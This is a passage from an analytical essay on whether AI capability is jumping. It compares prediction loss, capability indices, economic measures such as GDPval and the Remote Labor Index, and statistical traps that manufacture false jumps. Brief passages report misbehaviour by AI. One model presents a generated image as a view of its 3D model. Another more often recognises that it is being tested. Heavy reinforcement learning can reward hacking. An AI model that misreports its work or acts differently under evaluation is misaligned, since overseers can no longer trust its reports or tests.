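If the break remained, a plot of loss against training compute would help explain it. New models further along the old curve would point to more compute, and new models on a lower curve would point to better methods. Records of when researchers discovered each improvement could then show whether the better methods came from a backlog of earlier discoveries or from faster research. If small experiments had already shown most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, AI systems from 2026 could not have found them.

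Measuring how much AI contributed to the newer discoveries would be harder, since AI may help by writing code or running experiments without proposing the main idea. The next year of data will also help distinguish a backlog from faster research. A backlog eventually runs out, so the loss should start to fall more slowly, whereas faster research should keep the curve steep. A second surge would be harder to interpret, and Pachocki thinks a similar surge of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

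### The same loss with different abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer accepts that loss is an excellent research tool. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, starting with the fact that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The published figures make the problem plain:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
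|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but the last scores more than ten points higher on the index than the first. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower index score, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes comparisons between the companies less reliable but does not affect the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5.

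The figures also rule out a simple conversion from loss to capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to Astra would have raised the AECI by 50 points, even without any progress in later training, but it rose by only 27. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed.

Trends in loss and capability have also broken at different times. Most of Epoch AI's capability measures sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI. If capability depended smoothly on loss alone, a break in one would appear in the other at the same time and with the same ratio.

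METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a 5 December note, which Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem. This skill raises scores on the ECI and the MCI, which let models write at length before answering. It isn't captured by loss, which scores each prediction separately, and OpenAI reports that reasoning step by step does not reduce perplexity. If OpenAI's recent models gained more from better prediction and less from better use of long outputs, their index scores could have kept rising at the usual pace.

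This fits the data, but it requires progress in one skill to have slowed just as progress in the other sped up. A simpler possibility is that a given fall in loss now adds less to benchmark scores than it used to. Testing old and new models on the same benchmarks, without letting them reason before answering, would help decide between the two explanations. If the new models were far ahead in that test but had a smaller lead when allowed long outputs, METR's explanation would look much stronger.

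### How a limit would change the measurement

Kaplan's other objections concern a possible rule requiring developers to keep their loss above a limit. 机器之心 lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing the last stage of training or formatting the test text differently from the training data. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so making it worse would cost a company almost nothing. Lowering a model's benchmark scores, by contrast, would usually mean selling a worse model or cheating in a way that auditors could detect.

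A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur. Ivanov (2026) points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that it could still be extremely capable. The losses of past models are probably more trustworthy in this respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no limit to avoid when they trained them.

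Kaplan also thinks a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. Among four Claude models that went through later training together, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

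### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much capability improves when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The statistical model predicted each reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. It explained 90% of the variation in scores.

For models with the same loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. Capability at a fixed loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the frontier (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that limiting loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to closed models.

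A percentage based on OpenAI's history may not apply to a company that can no longer improve its pretraining. That company would put more effort into later training, and might find more gains there than companies did when they could improve both. OpenAI's history also varies too much for a single percentage to describe it. Between GPT-4o and o3, for example, nearly all the progress came without a change in prediction loss.

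One reason critics gave for suspecting an artefact in the curve was that OpenAI's newer models might do well on the company's test code only because developers now train more heavily on code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the choice of collection made little difference to the 52%. This makes it less likely that testing on code badly distorted OpenAI's curve, although none of Ivanov's 19 models came from OpenAI's frontier series.

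### Reading a jump in loss

The average loss can fall by the same amount for very different reasons. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on difficult reasoning, and a new model raises their probability from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 9, or 0.022, which is a year of OpenAI's progress at the old rate. Slightly better guesses at every token, including routine punctuation and variable names, could produce the same fall. The average does not show which happened, so a developer should also publish the losses for different kinds of token.

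A sudden drop in loss is still useful evidence that pretraining has improved, if the text and the way of counting tokens are unchanged. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This ability matters to anyone who monitors models by reading what they write, and an index that lets every model reason at length can miss it.

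The size of a jump in general capability has to be measured by testing the finished model. By November 2026, OpenAI's loss was 4.6 years ahead of its old trend using METR's fit, or 6 to 15 months ahead using only records. Neither figure estimates how far ahead its models were in general capability, and the ECI shows no sign of a multi-year jump.

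## Using economic value and replaced labour as the unit

Prediction loss describes a model before anyone puts it to work. Economic units describe the work itself: how much a system can do that someone would pay for, and what changes once people use it. There are five main candidates:

| Unit | What it counts | True zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paid tasks | Tasks in a fixed collection on which the AI's work is good enough | Yes, but also a ceiling at 100% |
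| Money earned | The prices of the jobs that AI completes | Yes |
| Wages displaced | The pay of people whose work AI has taken over | Yes |
| Speed-up of workers | Time a job takes without AI, divided by time with it | Yes, though 1 means no effect |
| Growth of output | The change in goods and services produced, at constant prices | Yes, for output itself |

It therefore makes sense to say that one system earned twice as much as another, although, as with task lengths, that doesn't make it twice as capable. All five units also depend on things outside the AI system, such as wages, prices and how carefully people check its work.

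### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of paid tasks that AI can do, using tests that experienced professionals made from their own work. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, and take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a person's without being told which is which. On a subset of 220 tasks, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

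*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used whole projects instead. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. For the best agent, Manus, six projects passed, a rate of 2.5%.

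Both papers came out in October 2025, and a headline could have called either figure, 48% or 2.5%, the share of paid work that AI can do. The difference comes mostly from the choice of work. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with full instructions, while many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D models, which AI systems had trouble checking.

The ranking of models can also depend on whether one counts completed projects or their dollar value. On the Remote Labor Index, xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's completed projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's $858. With so few successes, one expensive project can reverse the order.

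By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The previous published record was 4.2%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that an early figure for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, so the missing projects can't explain its lead.

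The size of the jump is much less certain. The new models had better tools, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more. The older models' scores come from earlier set-ups, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the models. The starting rate is also uncertain. Six successes out of 240 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, so the sixfold rise since October 2025 could have been threefold or more than tenfold.

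An automated grader would have made the jump look even larger. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, which passed about 3% of the time. It then gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 pass rates of about 18% each, while human graders gave them 6% and 8%. It ranked the models almost correctly, but it would have made roughly a doubling look like a sixfold increase. One reason is that it didn't reliably open the files in professional software. GPT-5.5 had presented a generated picture as a view of its 3D model, which a grader could catch only by opening the model.

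Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation.

Researchers also disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because the effects of AI are so uneven. Their own test leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. That choice seems better for tracking frontier models but worse for estimating how much of today's work AI could do.

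### When AI becomes cheaper than a person

A small improvement can matter a great deal if it makes AI cheaper than the person who does the work now. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on one of their 220 tasks costs $361 on average, and that checking an AI's version costs $86. If the AI's version is good enough with probability w, and a professional otherwise does the task from scratch, the expected cost in dollars is

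cost = M + 86 + (1 − w) × 361

Here M is the price of running the model, which was under a dollar for GPT-5. Trying the AI first saves money only if w is above 86 ÷ 361, or about 24%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have raised the cost of the work, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut it by about 15%.

Now suppose that w rises by a steady 20 percentage points a year and that M is $1. Suppose also that 5% of people's own work is unusable, and that the firm stops checking the AI once it is equally reliable:

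| Year | AI success rate | Cheapest method | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Person alone | $361 | $0 |
| 2 | 35% | AI first, then a check | $322 | $39 |
| 3 | 55% | AI first, then a check | $249 | $112 |
| 4 | 75% | AI first, then a check | $177 | $184 |
| 5 | 95% | AI alone | $1 | $360 |

The success rate has no discontinuity, but the share of tasks the firm gives to AI goes from zero to 100% between the first and second years. The saving then grows by about $72 a year until the fifth year, when it grows by $176. At the previous rate, that increase would have taken 2.4 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 1.4 years. Most of the extra gain comes from the firm's decision to stop checking the AI's work.

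A whole economy would probably have a smoother curve than this firm, because different tasks become worth automating at different times. Even the 220 tasks range in value from about $13 to more than $4,000. The curve would jump visibly only if many tasks became worth automating at once, perhaps because they all depended on one missing skill, or because a regulator allowed unsupervised use everywhere on the same day.

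A price cut can also cause a crossing without any change in ability. Half the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, not far above the $150 that Fable 5 could spend on each. Mazeika and colleagues therefore propose a measure called autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of completing the set of projects when a client always uses the cheapest method that works. A successful AI version that costs more than the freelancer adds nothing to autoflation but counts fully towards the automation rate. If the developer halved its prices, autoflation could jump while the automation rate stayed the same.

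### The budget at which people catch up

In July 2026, METR proposed another way to compare the costs of people and AI, for problems where a score can improve bit by bit. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget, in dollars, at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually find the easy improvements cheaply and then slow down, so they are better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

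METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours. METR valued that time at $150 an hour and rounded the total to $2,500. Each agent started from a version that trained in about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300, meaning it had gained 1.3% by the time it had spent that much. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

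The horizon has a true zero, and it uses the size of each improvement instead of only a pass or a fail. But it is very sensitive to the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' results are the same in every row, but a tenfold change in the assumed human cost multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120, and the order of the two models changes.

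The horizon can also jump when an agent improves only slightly. At $2,500 for each 1%, people gain 0.4% per $1,000. Suppose an agent gains 1% almost at once and then 0.2% for every $1,000 it spends. People catch up at $5,000. If the agent's later rate rises to 0.3%, they catch up at $10,000, and at 0.39%, they catch up at $100,000. At 0.4% they never catch up, and the horizon is infinite. METR acknowledges that the measure stops working once agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's. For an agent close to that point, reporting the improvement at several fixed budgets would be better.

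### The price of constant quality

Customers also benefit when a company releases a better model at the old price, although no posted price has changed. Zhu estimated this hidden fall in price by joining 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The method is a hedonic regression, which statisticians also use for computers:

log p = α + βθ + δ

Here p is a model's price per token, θ is its capability, β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and δ is a separate number for each month, whose changes measure the change in price at constant capability. In Zhu's main estimate, β is typically 0.56 for each standard deviation of capability. If the average model on sale becomes one standard deviation more capable and the average price stays the same, δ falls by 0.56, so the price at constant capability is 43% lower.

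Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price over the same period gives a fall of only 7% a year. An August 2026 version of the paper had reported a faster fall, but Zhu found that a change of data source had distorted the last month of data. The data could not show whether the price of a completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses, had risen or fallen.

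The index fell in steps. In September 2025, it fell by as much as it would have in more than five months at its average pace. Zhu attributes 43% of that step to GPT-5 nano and another 21% to GPT-5 mini, which are smaller, cheaper versions of GPT-5. So a large step in the price of quality can come from models well below the frontier. In the first seven months of 2026, the index did not fall at all, although companies released much stronger models. The index is therefore a poor way to detect frontier jumps, and the uncertain spacing of the capability scale beneath it is a further problem.

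### Where other steps limit output

A real jump in capability can also lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

A simple model could produce both numbers. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them coding and the rest planning, reviewing and testing, and that each step has to wait for the one before. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours, the whole release takes 77, and the team can make 30% more releases. Suppose a new model then raises coding to ten times its original speed. Coding is now 3.6 times as fast as it was just before the new model, but the release still takes 68 hours, so releases rise by only another 14%. Even if coding took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the total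 gain to 56%.

Some of the extra code may instead have been less useful or gone into projects that nobody released. Downloads also did not rise to match the extra releases, which suggests that users gained less than the release figures imply.

Checking limits the speed-up in GDPval in a similar way. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the speed-up fell to 1.12 times once Patwardhan and colleagues added the time to check each result and redo the bad ones. Even if a model's work were always good enough, checking would still take 109 minutes on a task that takes a person 404 minutes, so the speed-up could not exceed 3.7 times. Staff surveys, such as Anthropic's, avoid this calculation by asking people how much faster they work, but the answers depend on which parts of the job people have in mind.

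Progress on the slow steps can have the opposite effect. In the software example, suppose coding stays at ten times its original speed and AI also makes the other 64 hours of work ten times faster. A release now takes about 10 hours instead of 68, so output rises more than sixfold. Someone who looked only at releases would see a much larger jump here than when coding sped up, and might credit the wrong model.

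### Successive doublings of world output

The broadest economic measure is world output. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses it to define a slow takeoff, a comparatively gradual transition to a world transformed by AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. World output has grown at roughly 3% a year in recent decades, a rate at which doubling takes more than 20 years, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by comparison.

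Suppose world output grows from 100 to 110, 125, 150, 200 and then 400 in successive years. It doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If output instead grows from 100 to 103, 106, 109, 113 and then 226, it doubles in one year with no four-year doubling beforehand, so the takeoff is fast. The definition doesn't require a capability index, and changing the currency makes no difference. Christiano expected the first pattern because weaker AI systems should already be very useful, and widely used, before the most powerful ones exist.

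The main objection is that economic output lags behind capability. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDP growth and adoption rates lagging indicators, and point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that regulation and other obstacles could keep AI from having much effect on GDP until very late. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose the ability to steer events before growth accelerated.

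The lag can produce errors in both directions. If capability jumped overnight and businesses took five years to reorganise around it, world output might pass the test for a slow takeoff. If capability rose steadily but governments banned its use and then lifted every ban at once, output might fail the test. Christiano's definition is therefore useful for asking how much warning we will get from the economy, but it can't settle whether capability itself is continuous.

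Measured output also depends on how statisticians adjust for quality. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of existing consumer software without adjusting for the capability of new products. If customers spent the same amount on AI every year, a 7% annual fall in price would mean they bought about 7% more each year. With the quality-adjusted fall of 40%, they would have bought about 67% more. Neither figure measures general capability, and they differ only because of the price index.

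### Capability or adoption

The case for economic units is that they measure what people care about. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI can do and at what price, and it can't learn that from a ten-point rise on a benchmark index. Paid work also includes requirements that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as opening the right files and delivering something a client can use. Measuring AI by time horizons relies on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index's projects does not fall as human completion time rises.

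The case against economic units is strongest for displaced wages. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* describes a tool that combines average salaries with the number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI. That number passed 100,000 in the first half of 2026. If each job paid $80,000, the lost wages would be $8 billion a year. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses companies that simply stop hiring. AI can also create work for the same people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. A sudden rise in the dashboard's total could follow a new model, a recession or a change in how executives explain job cuts to investors.

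The tests built from paid work suffer less from this problem because researchers can hold prices and institutions fixed. They can give an old and a new model the same projects, tools and budget, have the same people judge the results, and value those results at the same wages. A jump under those conditions comes from the models. Researchers can then change one condition at a time, such as letting the new model spend more or dropping the human check, to find out how much each change adds to the new model's economic value.

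## Finding real jumps among many uneven metrics

AI systems improve at different rates on different tasks, so at almost any time one measure shows rapid progress while another shows none. By July 2026, the record on the Remote Labor Index had nearly quadrupled from its last published value, but Zhu's quality-adjusted price index had not fallen since January. Anyone who checks enough measures will find a jump in one of them, and then has to work out whether it reflects a jump in general capability.

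### How searching produces false alarms

Suppose an analyst checks 40 metrics, and noise alone gives each one a 5% chance of appearing to jump. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The false-alarm rate for each metric may also be higher than 5%. Ho and colleagues found a rate of 38% in their simulations, and at that rate, four independent indices would have an 85% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

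Real AI metrics are not independent. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The table shows how correlation changes the result for 40 metrics, if their errors follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms when there are any |
|---|---|---|
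| 0 | 87% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 4.6 |
| 0.73 | 28% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 5% | 40 |

Every row averages two false alarms per search. When metrics are correlated, fewer searches produce any false alarms, but those that do tend to produce several at once, so seven metrics that jump together may all reflect one chance event.

The chance of a false alarm depends on the correlation between the metrics' deviations from their trends. Epoch AI notes that comparing models of very different ages inflates the 0.73 figure, so this correlation is probably lower. The chance of a false alarm is therefore probably between 28% and 87%.

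The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of metrics. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 40 metrics below 5%, each metric is allowed a 0.125% chance. If errors are normal, a jump must then be 3.0 standard errors above trend instead of 1.6. This works whatever the correlations between metrics, but it is too strict when they are strong. An analyst who can estimate the correlations could instead use them to simulate all 40 metrics many times under steady progress, recording the largest deviation in each simulation. An observed deviation then counts as a jump if it exceeds the largest deviation in 95% of the simulations.

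The correction has to cover everything the analyst tried, including different scoring rules and groups of models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this point about BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. It counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, or some 88,000 combinations. An index with several axes also gives the analyst several chances to find a jump.

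### How a benchmark can manufacture a jump

A larger sample would remove many chance jumps, but some false jumps come from the way a benchmark works and would appear every time. All-or-nothing scoring is the best-known cause. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its reliability on each step rises by five percentage points a year:

| Year | Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
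|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 85% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% |

Reliability per step shows no discontinuity. But the last gain on the whole task equals 2.1 years of progress at the earlier average rate, so AI Impacts' linear formula gives a discontinuity of about 13 months.

Longer tasks exaggerate the effect, as the earlier example of falling hourly error rates showed for time horizons. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for steps, assuming that reliability stays constant and one mistake ruins the task.

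Reliability did not stay constant in experiments by Sinha and colleagues, who gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. A training method that removed this weakness could greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do, even if its accuracy on the first step stayed the same. That would be a real change in the model, so an analyst should measure reliability at several points in a task before attributing a jump to the scoring.

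Scores also rise sharply when many questions have about the same difficulty. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a model series would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but two and a half years on WeirdML. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI scores might report a sudden advance in reasoning.

Averaging results over easy and hard questions can hide progress, which then appears all at once. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in several datasets by difficulty and found that, as models grew, results on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while results on the easiest improved, got worse, and then improved again. The early trends can cancel out, keeping the average flat until both groups improve together.

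Saturation usually hides jumps, but it can also magnify small errors. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, one percentage point corresponds to half an ECI point at a score of 50% and 2.6 points at 95%. At such high scores, a few wrongly marked answers could therefore look like more than two months of progress.

Scores on a benchmark with faulty questions may level off well below 100%. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task properly might score only 84%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown, but 80.9% was already close to that possible ceiling.

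Leaked answers raise scores. If a model would normally solve half the questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, its score rises from 50% to 60%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports growing contamination of this kind and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead, though OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

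A change in test conditions can produce a jump even when the questions stay the same. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but it averaged 55% in 16 runs by Epoch AI. Adding the reported score to a series of Epoch AI's own results would create a false jump of ten points. Correcting for faulty questions can have a larger effect. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's main tiers, so its current ECI method rescales those scores so that 57% becomes 100%. A raw score of 40% becomes 70%, and anyone comparing corrected and uncorrected scores could mistake the difference for progress.

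Finally, a long gap between releases makes the next step larger. At 14 ECI points a year, a model released two months after the last record should gain about 2 points, and one released after eight months about 9. Subtracting the elapsed time, as AI Impacts did, corrects for this if the dates are comparable.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about manufactured jumps long before the current frontier models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. A typical case is three-digit addition, where models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

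Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule could explain such results. If p is the probability of getting one token right, the chance of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is roughly p^L, which rises steeply with p when the answer is long. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. They tested four GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks and found that the sharp improvement became gradual when they counted wrong tokens instead of exactly correct answers, although the models' outputs were the same.

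They also gave the models more questions, because a small test can make a weak model look incapable. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time gets a five-token answer right only 0.24% of the time, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. On the larger tests, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice answers. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks without claimed emergence used the same rules. A more direct test rescored the LaMDA models' multiple-choice answers using the probabilities the models had assigned, and the jumps disappeared. Researchers also created jumps in image models, for instance by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

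Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, objected that people often want the exact answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is no more useful for being close. Wei also pointed to tasks, such as writing words in a phonetic alphabet, where the rate of improvement changed sharply even under smooth scoring. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticised the choice of smooth score. For example, a model that answers 2,724 for 4,237 + 5,487 may have only one token wrong, but it is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9,724.

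Both sides were partly right. Smooth scoring is better for testing whether the underlying skill changed abruptly, while exact scoring is better for finding when the model became useful. A jump in usefulness can matter a great deal even if the skill improved steadily, but it does not show that AI research suddenly sped up.

Later experiments found changes that smooth scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same text. On eight of twelve tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU, it stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. (These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's because the text and tokens differ.) The same pattern appeared when they measured the probability that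 a model gave to the correct answer. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so this was a change in slope rather than a jump in level.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size from different random starting points and found a different pattern. On long addition problems, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the method and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained visible under a continuous measure of error.

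They also partly reset and retrained a small language model 80 times, and its MMLU scores again fell into two groups. One group was near zero, and the other was at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Much of that jump therefore came from learning to answer in the required format. A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), links sudden gains during training to when a model learns which parts of the text to attend to for a task.

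These results are compatible with smooth averages. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions on twelve benchmarks across two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. An average over that many models would rise gradually even if each model had learned a skill suddenly. But frontier developers usually can't afford to repeat their largest training runs, so a surprising result from one new model might partly reflect luck.

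Some irregular curves are not jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction or rose suddenly. For one common-sense test, the curve was irregular in one study and smooth in another that used a different set-up. Researchers should at least try a second set-up before treating a sharp rise as a fact about models.

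### Four metrics and three accelerations

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison is a good example of how to test several broad metrics together. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. For each metric, Epoch AI tried eight curves:

- one straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
- connected straight lines with a possible break
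- a line whose slope rises logarithmically
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

Because a flexible curve will often fit old data well but predict new data badly, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from later results. It then repeated both steps, adding one more result each time. The main comparison used prediction errors over six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

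With so few models, one unusual result could determine which curve ranked first. Epoch AI checked this by leaving out single results, or blocks of a tenth of the data when it used daily values. If another curve outranked the top one in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it among the best. On the first three metrics, the best included several accelerating curves as well as the separate lines for reasoning models, so the acceleration is better established than its shape.

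Cross-validation doesn't remove all hindsight. When Epoch AI decided to give reasoning models their own line, it already knew they had done well. Forecasters in early 2024 could not have used that division.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may explain this, since models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Another possible explanation is the short record before reasoning models. Running old and new models with more attempts and ordinary tools would help separate the two explanations. If an acceleration then appeared, the restrictions would be the more likely cause.

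### Whether agreement is independent evidence

The four metrics share much of their data, so the accelerations in three of them are not three separate confirmations. The ECI's current inputs include METR's time horizons, WeirdML, and the FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and mock AIME tests that Epoch AI used in its mathematics index. An error in one of those tests could therefore affect two indices.

As a rough estimate, if k indices have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent indices would. For three indices with a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.25, so the second and third indices together add only a quarter as much information as one independent index would.

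AI Impacts avoided a similar kind of double counting in its historical work. It did not think near-copies of a metric were worth investigating separately. For example, if explosive power per gram jumped, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the explosive would probably jump too.

It is less of a problem for indices to share models than to share questions. If a new model really is much better, several good tests should show it, and a jump that appears in all of them is less likely to come from one faulty test. But the tests still cover the same few releases. If three indices start rising faster when reasoning models arrive, they are evidence of only one historical change, and they can't show how often such changes happen.

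The three metrics that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, which developers target in training, and this further limits the conclusion. The most useful additional test would have new questions, a different scoring method and a subject that developers had not targeted. An acceleration on that test would be much better evidence of a general change than an acceleration on a fourth mathematics index.

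### A procedure for checking a jump

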